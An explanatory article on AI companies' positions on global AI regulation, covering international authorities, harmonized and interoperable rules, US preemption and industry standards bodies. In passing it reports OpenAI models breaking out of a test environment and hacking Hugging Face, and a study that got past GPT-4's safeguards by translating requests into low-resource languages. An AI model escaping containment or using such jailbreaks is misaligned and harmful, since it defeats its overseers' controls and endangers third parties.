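# AI companies' positions on global AI regulation and national regulatory patchworks

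## What companies mean by global rules, compatible rules and a patchwork

Governments regulate artificial intelligence country by country, and in the United States also state by state. The companies that build the most capable systems offer much the same product in all of these places, and since 2023 several of them have asked governments to bring the rules closer together. Their requests mostly concern frontier models, the few most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify these by the computing power used to train them or by what the models can do in tests.

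Companies use loose terms for the rules they want. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its plan for a US federal law, OpenAI makes four requests that a government could grant independently: "harmonized legal frameworks", "compatible safety frameworks" among democracies, "interoperable audits across jurisdictions", and an act of Congress to override state laws.

### Four arrangements

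An international authority is a body that several states set up and empower to inspect, audit or restrict AI development across borders. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the US had a chance to build a global mechanism for AI that could include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared the idea to the IAEA. A standards body, which writes technical tests and requirements, becomes an international authority only if states also let it inspect, audit or restrict AI development.

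Harmonization means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same. One example is the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which binds all 27 member states. Its full title, given on the *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, includes the words "harmonised rules". Different regulators can still enforce the same rules. National authorities do most of the enforcement under the Act, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and delegates that work to its AI Office. So the maker of a frontier model deals with one European regulator, while the maker of a CV-sorting tool may deal with several, all applying the same law.

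Under interoperability, jurisdictions keep different but compatible rules, so that one test, report or audit satisfies several of them. Countries do something similar when they accept each other's driving licences but keep their own speed limits. OpenAI wants common standards for audits so that an auditor's work in one place counts in another. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs a wider effort to make safety practices interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions and the supply chain.

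The fourth arrangement is one national law that preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same subject. Congress can limit which state laws it preempts and for how long. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt only state laws on frontier safety and leave the states free to legislate on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

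### Two patchworks

Companies use "patchwork" to mean differing rules on the same matter in different jurisdictions. They complain about two patchworks and often use the same word for both.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane warns of a patchwork of US state laws that regulators struggle to enforce and consumers struggle to follow, and that pull developers' resources away from safety work. The patchwork among countries is a different problem. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the United States has none, and other governments are writing their own. OpenAI addresses this international patchwork when it promises to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, and deciding when development should slow or stop.

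Federal preemption does not reduce the patchwork of rules among countries. Congress can displace a California statute but not a European one, so a developer would have the same obligations to the European Commission after a preemption law as before. Similarly, if Washington and Brussels agreed to accept each other's audits, California could still add its own duties unless Congress or a treaty prevented it.

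Lehane argues that a single national standard would put the US in the strongest position to build a global approach based on democratic values. As a claim about bargaining, this may well be right, since a government with one rule has something definite to offer other governments. But the benefit depends on those governments choosing to follow, and the EU already has its own law to defend.

### Who makes the rule, and how strict it is

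Arguments about patchworks tend to leave two more questions unclear: who makes the rules and how strict they are. The rule-maker can be a state, a national government, or a body above both. Strictness covers what the rules demand of developers and who can punish or stop them. Both a single rule and fifty separate ones can be strict or light.

In proposals from June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both want the US federal government to test frontier models, but they disagree about what powers it should have. Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing body for testing AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend fixes but could not block a release. Under Anthropic's proposal, which is modelled on aviation safety, the government could block or reverse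 a deployment that failed its tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision markup of OpenAI's plan, calls this a sharply different answer to the same question.

Drafts in Washington vary in the same way. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a strict national rule that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws. President Trump objects to how burdensome state laws are as well as how many there are. His executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". A company's call for "one national standard" therefore doesn't specify what the standard should require.

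Changing who makes the rules can also change how strict they are. If Congress removes state laws and puts little in their place, companies will face lighter rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that critics in both parties feared something like this from Trump's order and worried that a ban on state regulation would be a gift to the largest AI companies.

### One release under each arrangement

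Under current law, a developer that releases a new frontier model worldwide on a single day may have to meet its first European duty well before the launch. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets a threshold of training compute or high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. That can happen during training. In the same notice, the developer may argue that the model should not be classified as posing "systemic risk". Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but only in the European market.

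In the United States, the same developer publishes its safety framework and risk assessments to comply with California and New York law, and reports serious incidents. Lehane finds that the state laws share a core of disclosure, incident reporting and audits. None of these requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Developers also let CAISI test models before release, under partnerships with it.

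Here is how the same release would go under each of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer files, and with whom | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| International authority | Test results or an audit with the authority, plus whatever national laws still require | The authority, if its members gave it that power; national regulators, if they kept theirs |
| Harmonized rules | The same documents with each jurisdiction's regulator, or with one shared regulator | Each regulator in its own territory, on the same grounds |
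| Interoperable rules | One test report or audit that every regulator accepts, plus local extras | Each regulator in its own territory, on its own grounds |
| One national law with preemption | In the US, one federal filing in place of several state ones; abroad, no change | In the US, whomever Congress names, or nobody; abroad, the same regulators as before |

An international authority can monitor AI across national borders, but it doesn't necessarily reduce paperwork. Unless its members agree to drop their own requirements, its requirements add to theirs.

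Harmonized and interoperable rules look the same to a company's compliance staff until a test has a bad result. If a test finds that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, regulators under harmonized rules all judge that finding against the same limit, so the model should pass everywhere or fail everywhere. Under interoperable rules, regulators all accept the finding, but one may forbid the release while another only requires the developer to publish the finding. The developer avoids the cost of a second test but is no more certain of the outcome.

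Under OpenAI's proposed preemption, the developer would decide on release in the US. The law would set a deadline for CAISI, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

### Two hard cases

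Some proposals do not fit neatly into one category. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks and share the technology with "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". As described so far, it would be a standards body that could put pressure on governments by withholding the technology from countries that refuse the rules. That is weaker than an international authority with the power to inspect data centers or halt training runs. The forum would lead to harmonized rules if its members wrote its standards into their own laws, and would become an authority over them if they let its inspectors in.

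Either way, the forum would not bind countries that stayed outside it, so a patchwork would remain between members and non-members. Much therefore depends on who joins, and OpenAI has described the membership differently at different times. In May, Lehane spoke of a global body that could include China. In June, after a meeting of company chiefs and G7 leaders, Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quoted Lehane describing a space for "the different democratic countries".

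The other hard case is a group of states that pass nearly the same law. While there is no federal law, Lehane wants states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until they add up to a national standard in practice. OpenAI calls this route reverse federalism, in which states align first and Congress then turns the shared text into one national law. The first stage is harmonization among states, not preemption, because each state keeps the power to legislate and can amend its law at the next session.

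The state laws have already diverged. Illinois lawmakers adopted elements of the California and New York laws and added a duty to hire an independent auditor. This difference probably costs developers less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because a developer with one model and one safety framework can show the Illinois audit anywhere. The patchwork would become a serious problem if two states made demands that no developer could meet at once. Lehane warns of "policy creep" but gives no example of such a clash, and OpenAI's own plan describes the three states' frameworks as sharing common requirements. On frontier safety, the patchwork among US states is so far more a predicted burden than a present one. State laws on chatbots, children and hiring vary more, and most of them would fall outside the preemption that OpenAI asks for.

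### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, places heavier duties on high-risk uses such as exam scoring and CV sorting, requires transparency for some others, and leaves the rest alone. It covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. An amending law passed this year delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical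 standards. The first standard came out only in October. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. California and New York have frontier safety laws, and Illinois lawmakers passed theirs almost unanimously. By June the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under Trump's order. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though the accord's text allows that laws might follow. Altman said that in some sense it "has no real power", according to *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan,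 2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI in the same week in September that company chiefs asked the United Nations for cooperation, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026). The US government was meanwhile exploring a hotline with China, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

The main change since October is the midterm election, which is set to give Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of US state rules to outlast the election, but they see an opening for a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. A federal standard would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

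## An international authority for the most powerful AI

On 22 May 2023, six months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI asked for an international authority in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post is about future AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI, the usual name for AI that can do most work as well as people. The founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

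### The 2023 proposal

The founders want the leading developers to coordinate and suggest two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to cap how much frontier models' abilities grow each year, with a new organization to back the agreement.

They compare this organization to the IAEA. It would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer meets safety standards, limit how widely a model is deployed and set security requirements for it. A developer whose next model exceeded the threshold might have to open it to inspectors and release it only to vetted users until the inspectors were satisfied.

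Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might one day require, without any government having to act. Individual countries would then put it into law. The founders say the world will probably need the agency "eventually", but they give no date, no number for the threshold and no penalty for breaking the rules.

The founders said the agency should focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. The founders placed all the AI of 2023 below it because they judged its risks to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

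### Four premises

The case for such a body depends on four assumptions: the risk is extreme, it crosses borders, anyone who slows down alone will be overtaken, and inspectors can track the computing power that dangerous systems need.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called such fears overblown and that President Trump called the existential threat a "hoax". Supporters of the authority can reply that a real chance of irreversible harm is enough to justify a precaution. They can also point to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out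 of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. This is good evidence that a developer can lose control of an agent for a while, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. Taken alone, the incident is a stronger argument for a body that investigates accidents than for one that caps capability.

It is harder to deny that the risk crosses borders, since people can copy a model or use it from anywhere. But most frontier developers answer to the government of either the United States or China, so two national laws could cover most of them. Russia's deputy UN ambassador argued at the September session that each state should decide on its own controls. However, under national laws alone, neither Washington nor Beijing can check whether the other enforces its rules, and each has a motive to be lenient with its own companies. That is a reason for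 the two governments to verify each other's enforcement, though it does not obviously call for a body of 193 members.

OpenAI's later statements rely most on the premise that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argue that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). This argument suits whichever company is ahead, because it excuses that company from slowing down until everyone does. A company can also slow down alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but a competitive disadvantage need not mean losing the race. Still, a short pause shows little about the effects of a long one. If the premise is true of companies, it is also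 true of countries, so a group of democracies could not slow down for long either while Chinese developers carried on.

The founders were cautious about tracking computing power and energy use, writing that it could "go a long way" and give "some hope" that an international authority was workable. How workable it is depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear material.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

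States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors weigh, seal, film and sample it to check that none has gone missing. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Plutonium is hard to make, gives off radiation and can't be copied.

A trained model is a file, and someone who steals it can run it on any sufficiently large set of chips. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that developers train frontier models inside data centers with little outside visibility, and that inspectors cannot simply look at a model as they can at an aircraft or an enrichment plant. The same chips can run a chatbot and later train its successor. Training methods also improve, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold of computing power become more capable every year.

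The best reply is that the chips are physical. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs a great many of them and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to use this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. They would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data center. This might well catch the largest runs, but it would do much less about a stolen model or a smaller run that better methods had made dangerous.

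The IAEA is weaker at enforcement than its admirers tend to suggest. It cannot punish a state that breaks its agreement, but its board can report the state to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. After the board reported North Korea in 1993, the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections, though they accept some voluntarily. Those five include the US and China, the two countries that an AI authority would most need to inspect. The agency's safety standards for power plants are advisory.

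The authority proposed in 2023, which could restrict deployment by any developer above the threshold, would need powers over the leading states that the IAEA has never had. Still, the IAEA shows that rival governments can agree to inspections during an arms race. SiliconANGLE notes that the agency dates from 1957, when the US and the Soviet Union were both building up their arsenals.

### The exemption and the EU AI Act

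OpenAI's wish to spare weaker models looks different in light of its lobbying in Brussels. Billy Perrigo's June 2023 TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described a white paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default, which would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied the high-risk label to systems whose output people could mistake for human work. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the default label and gave general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties.

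On paper, OpenAI's request to Brussels is consistent with the founders' proposal for an authority. The founders asked for strict rules above a high threshold and light ones below it, and OpenAI asked for light rules on GPT-3, a model few people now consider dangerous. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The Act as passed presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, about thirty times more, so it exempts a model like GPT-3 from its heaviest duties.

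The lobbying weakens the proposal as evidence of what regulation OpenAI would accept. Every product it sold in May 2023 fell under the exemption, including the much stronger GPT-4, while the strict rules applied to products it had yet to build. Two days after the post on superintelligence, Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within the week. A company can sincerely want a future authority while resisting a current regulator, but only the regulator could have hurt OpenAI's business.

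### From a world body to a US-led one

The 2023 post does not mention the United States or China, and it calls for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI. About a year later, in a July 2024 article for the Washington Post, Altman described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the US on one side and China and Russia on the other, as GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reports. He now presented the IAEA as only one of several possible models. Another was a fund that countries could draw on to build computing capacity if they followed democratic rules for AI. He still wanted dialogue with China.

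In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a tougher approach, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, keep advanced chips from rivals and gain military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

OpenAI kept returning to the idea of a world body. In November 2025 it asked for governments to cooperate on bioterrorism and self-improving AI, and for frontier labs to agree on ways to reduce racing, according to Rediff (2025). In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said that the world may need something like an IAEA, and stressed that it must respond rapidly to change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. In May, Chris Lehane suggested a body led by the US with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea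 of global AI watchdog* (2026). On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organization should enable countries to act together, if necessary by slowing down work on frontier models. This repeats the 2023 proposal to cap growth, but does not give a number.

Nine days later, at a lunch during the G7 summit in France, the idea became a forum for democracies. Altman spoke first among the company chiefs. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended, as did Trump and several other heads of government. Lehane said afterwards that common standards could lead to "continued access to the frontier models", Semafor reported. Access was a concern because the Trump administration had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models the week before. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which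 he once chaired. That body coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries, including China, and has no legal power over any of them.

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman explicitly offered access as a reward for following the forum's rules. He wrote that the forum could also be a "governance mechanism over the labs". The IAEA offers a similar incentive, since its members get help with civilian nuclear technology. But Altman's incentive works only on countries that need American models. China has its own models, and its developers give many of them away, so a country that dislikes the forum's terms can use those instead.

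Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the companies' offer as one to share oversight between governments and the companies themselves. It advises the G7 to accept if government and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable. That seems right, because without enforceable standards the forum would have no way to respond to a member company that ignored it.

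By 21 September, OpenAI was asking for a mechanism to make national and international standards complementary, and for common measurements and incident reports. One section of its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is headed "The United States should lead".

### The United Nations, September 2026

The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the US would watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A US-led forum without the US government is hard to picture. Trump refused a body above states, but he had not ruled out every deal with Beijing, since he was due to discuss AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, within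 days.

Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France called. Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives both lists, and neither includes an inspectorate that could halt a training run. Amodei's ban needs China, unlike the coalition he proposed in 2024, but the two could coexist because rivals can compete for the lead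 and still agree on bioweapons.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim in July, wanted developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He sees the greatest danger in the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he warned against letting fear drive decisions. His objection is a problem for any authority that restricts the strongest models, since restriction can preserve the lead of those who already have them. Open release also carries a risk, because nobody can recall a model once it is out.

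Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the US that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He presumably had in mind groups such as a forum of democracies led by Washington. China has backed UN-centred governance and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. All 193 UN member states took part in the first session of the UN's own dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but the dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no inspectors.

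The position of Chinese developers is much less clear. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to brief the Council, but *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) lists only Altman, Amodei, Delangue and the scientist Yoshua Bengio as invited speakers. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. That pledge is voluntary and does not cover foreign inspectors, whom a world body would need such companies to let in. So far, the Chinese government has spoken for these companies in nearly all cases.

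### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's latest version, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In 2023 the two wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky, difficult and perhaps impossible without global surveillance. They now say they would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

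They suggest tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. An inspector could check the score quickly by running the model on text it had never seen. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do as agents after further training, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss that difference. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual worry but harder to quantify.

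Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen if the rules were broken. The post does include a measure, which the 2023 proposal lacked, but the earlier proposal provided for an inspector.

Britain may provide a forum for negotiating an international authority. On the same day, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would include independent checks. Hassabis, who has his own plan for a standards body, supports the compact. The G20 includes both the US and China, so it is a better venue than the G7 for anything that depends on both countries.

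### Asking for restraint while releasing models

The companies are open to the charge that they ask the world for restraint while they keep releasing models. In the week of Altman's Financial Times article, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on the market. Altman and Pachocki call for a body able to slow development, but the first goal they list in the same post is an automated AI researcher. They expect AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress within a few years.

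OpenAI answers that cautious labs need shared rules so that they are not left behind, and that its researchers need the most powerful AI to make enough progress on safety. The risk of being overtaken is a fair reason for one company not to stop alone, but the argument would be stronger if OpenAI had said which limit it would accept once its rivals did. The federal tester it wants in the United States could not block a release.

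## Compatible national rules and shared industry standards

On 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI's founders asked for a world agency, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The plan leaves each country to write its own law, and any government could begin it alone. Microsoft's later papers discuss how to make those laws compatible, so that a developer does not have to prove the same thing to every regulator.

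### Licences for models and data centres

The blueprint has five points. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing safety frameworks, especially the one the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished four months earlier, and to require "safety brakes" on AI that controls power grids, water systems or traffic. It also wants legal duties to match how companies build and sell AI. One of the other two points covers computing power for academics and nonprofits as well as transparency, and the other covers partnerships between government and business on the technology's social effects.

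Most of the detail concerns who owes which duty.

| Layer | Who has the duty | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, such as a bank's lending tool | The organization that uses AI to provide the service | Obey existing law: a bank that may not discriminate by race in mortgages may not do so with AI either |
| The most capable models | The developer | A licence from a new agency, with notice of large training runs, risk assessments, tests by inside and outside experts, and monitoring after release |
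| Data centres that train or run those models | The operator | A licence covering cybersecurity and physical security, checks on some customers, and perhaps reports of computing use large enough to be a training run |

Altman had asked Congress for licences a week earlier, and Microsoft endorsed the idea. Licensing would at first apply above a threshold of training compute, and later above one based on tested capabilities. Microsoft would have needed licences itself, since it built the Iowa data centre where OpenAI developed GPT-4. It said that smaller operators could qualify too, but it left governments to set the terms that would determine whether they could afford to.

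Microsoft argues that domestic rules cannot be enough because a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are trivial to move between countries. The licences would also provide "a footing for international cooperation" among countries with shared safety goals, because they would give foreign regulators something definite to recognize.

### Accepting a test and accepting a verdict

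A month later, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that under recognition, an AI system that one jurisdiction certified as safe should also qualify as safe in another. His model was aviation, where common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let an aeroplane fly between Brussels and New York without being refitted on the way. He wanted the EU, the other G7 members, India and Indonesia to agree on shared principles, and supported a voluntary G7 code that governments would then write into their own systems. The code would include licences for the most capable models.

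Sharing approvals goes further than sharing tests. If Canada found that a model gives a novice modest help with a pathogen but approved it anyway, Japan would have to accept the approval as well as the finding. Companies call both arrangements interoperable, but only shared approvals stop the importing country from deciding for itself whether to allow a model. OpenAI's request for interoperable audits is closer to sharing tests.

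*Global governance* (Smith and Crampton 2024) summarizes Microsoft's 2024 study of international institutions, which places interoperability within a scheme of three layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Microsoft wants the international layer to manage globally significant risks, make regulation interoperable and achieve "inclusive progress", meaning that the benefits spread widely. International bodies would work towards these goals by monitoring risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to resources. Smith and Crampton describe the International Civil Aviation Organization as a body whose standards governments mostly enforce at home. Microsoft is right to list global risks separately from interoperability, because two regulators can have compatible rules and both miss a danger that arises in a third country.

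### What sharing would save

The first argument for interoperability is that it avoids duplicate testing. The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures dangerous knowledge, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. A second regulator that gives the same model the same test will get about the same score and learn almost nothing. For a frontier developer, the cost of repeating the test is probably minor compared with the cost of training. Delay matters more, since three consecutive 30-day national reviews would hold up a release for 90 days.

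That argument applies only when regulators repeat the same test. A second regulator running its own tests may find problems the first one missed, and a developer that knows every country will use the same test can train its model to pass it. Regulators should share results freely but keep some variety in how they test.

Small countries have more to gain from cooperation. Few governments can hire people who know how to test a frontier model for help with cyberattacks. A country that cannot do so must either take the developer's word or rely on others' tests. It could rely on the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested such models for three years. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, though it does not seek to mandate any.

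But test results from one country do not always apply in another. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University showed in 2023 that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data. South Africa would have learned little about this weakness from a British test in English. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a detailed report on the information a model can provide about pathogens is itself dangerous. Developers have discussed showing some results only to trusted experts, and a small country with no experts in that group would again have to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

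### The weakest regulator

If every country accepts every other country's certificate, a developer can apply wherever approval is easiest. The most lenient regulator would then set the effective standard for every country, and a strict country would have given up the protection of its own rules for convenience.

Smith's own example shows that this can happen even among serious regulators. Authorities around the world relied heavily on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the US regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing staff. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Europe's regulator then insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

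Supporters of recognition can reasonably reply that countries can first agree on a minimum standard, as they do in ICAO, and keep the right to suspend recognition when something goes wrong, as they did with the 737 MAX. Countries can also accept each other's test results but make their own approval decisions. Market pressure sometimes favors stricter rules, since a developer with one model and one safety process may find it cheapest to satisfy the strictest large market and sell the same product everywhere. None of this helps much if the model's weights are already public, because regulators cannot withdraw them from use the way they can ground an aircraft.

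### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading companies have so far done much of the work of writing shared tests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says in *Our mission* that it "does not engage in lobbying". But it sends comments to US agencies and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026, so it has a voice in policy whether or not these activities legally count as lobbying.

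The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. They cover questions that any common standard would have to settle, such as how to measure training compute, when biological knowledge becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, how outsiders should assess a model, and how to respond to incidents. One of the latest covers testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages.

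In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models' safeguards, threats of theft or tampering, and worrying capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. This sharing is useful and would be hard to replace with rules, since competing companies have good reasons to keep such information to themselves.

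The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the Forum's mandates as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science, and helping people share information. The Forum cannot compel anyone, and none of these mandates lets it inspect a member, fine one or delay a release. Its board consists of one employee from each of the six member companies, and its operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes most of the companies and all of the governments that the resulting standards would affect.

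### A self-regulator without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger measure, an American organization called the Frontier AI Standards Body. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Developers would submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, which would have to be "substantial" to pay for good researchers and large-scale tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies had taken up the idea.

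Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of a shared standards body, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies now plan to go ahead without the government, and tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not specified what it could do to a firm that broke its rules. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it.

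The comparison with FINRA is weak without government backing. Federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI developer that disliked a ruling from the planned authority could presumably resign and release its model anyway. Hassabis's proposed body would therefore resemble FINRA only at its mandatory stage, which the companies cannot impose themselves.

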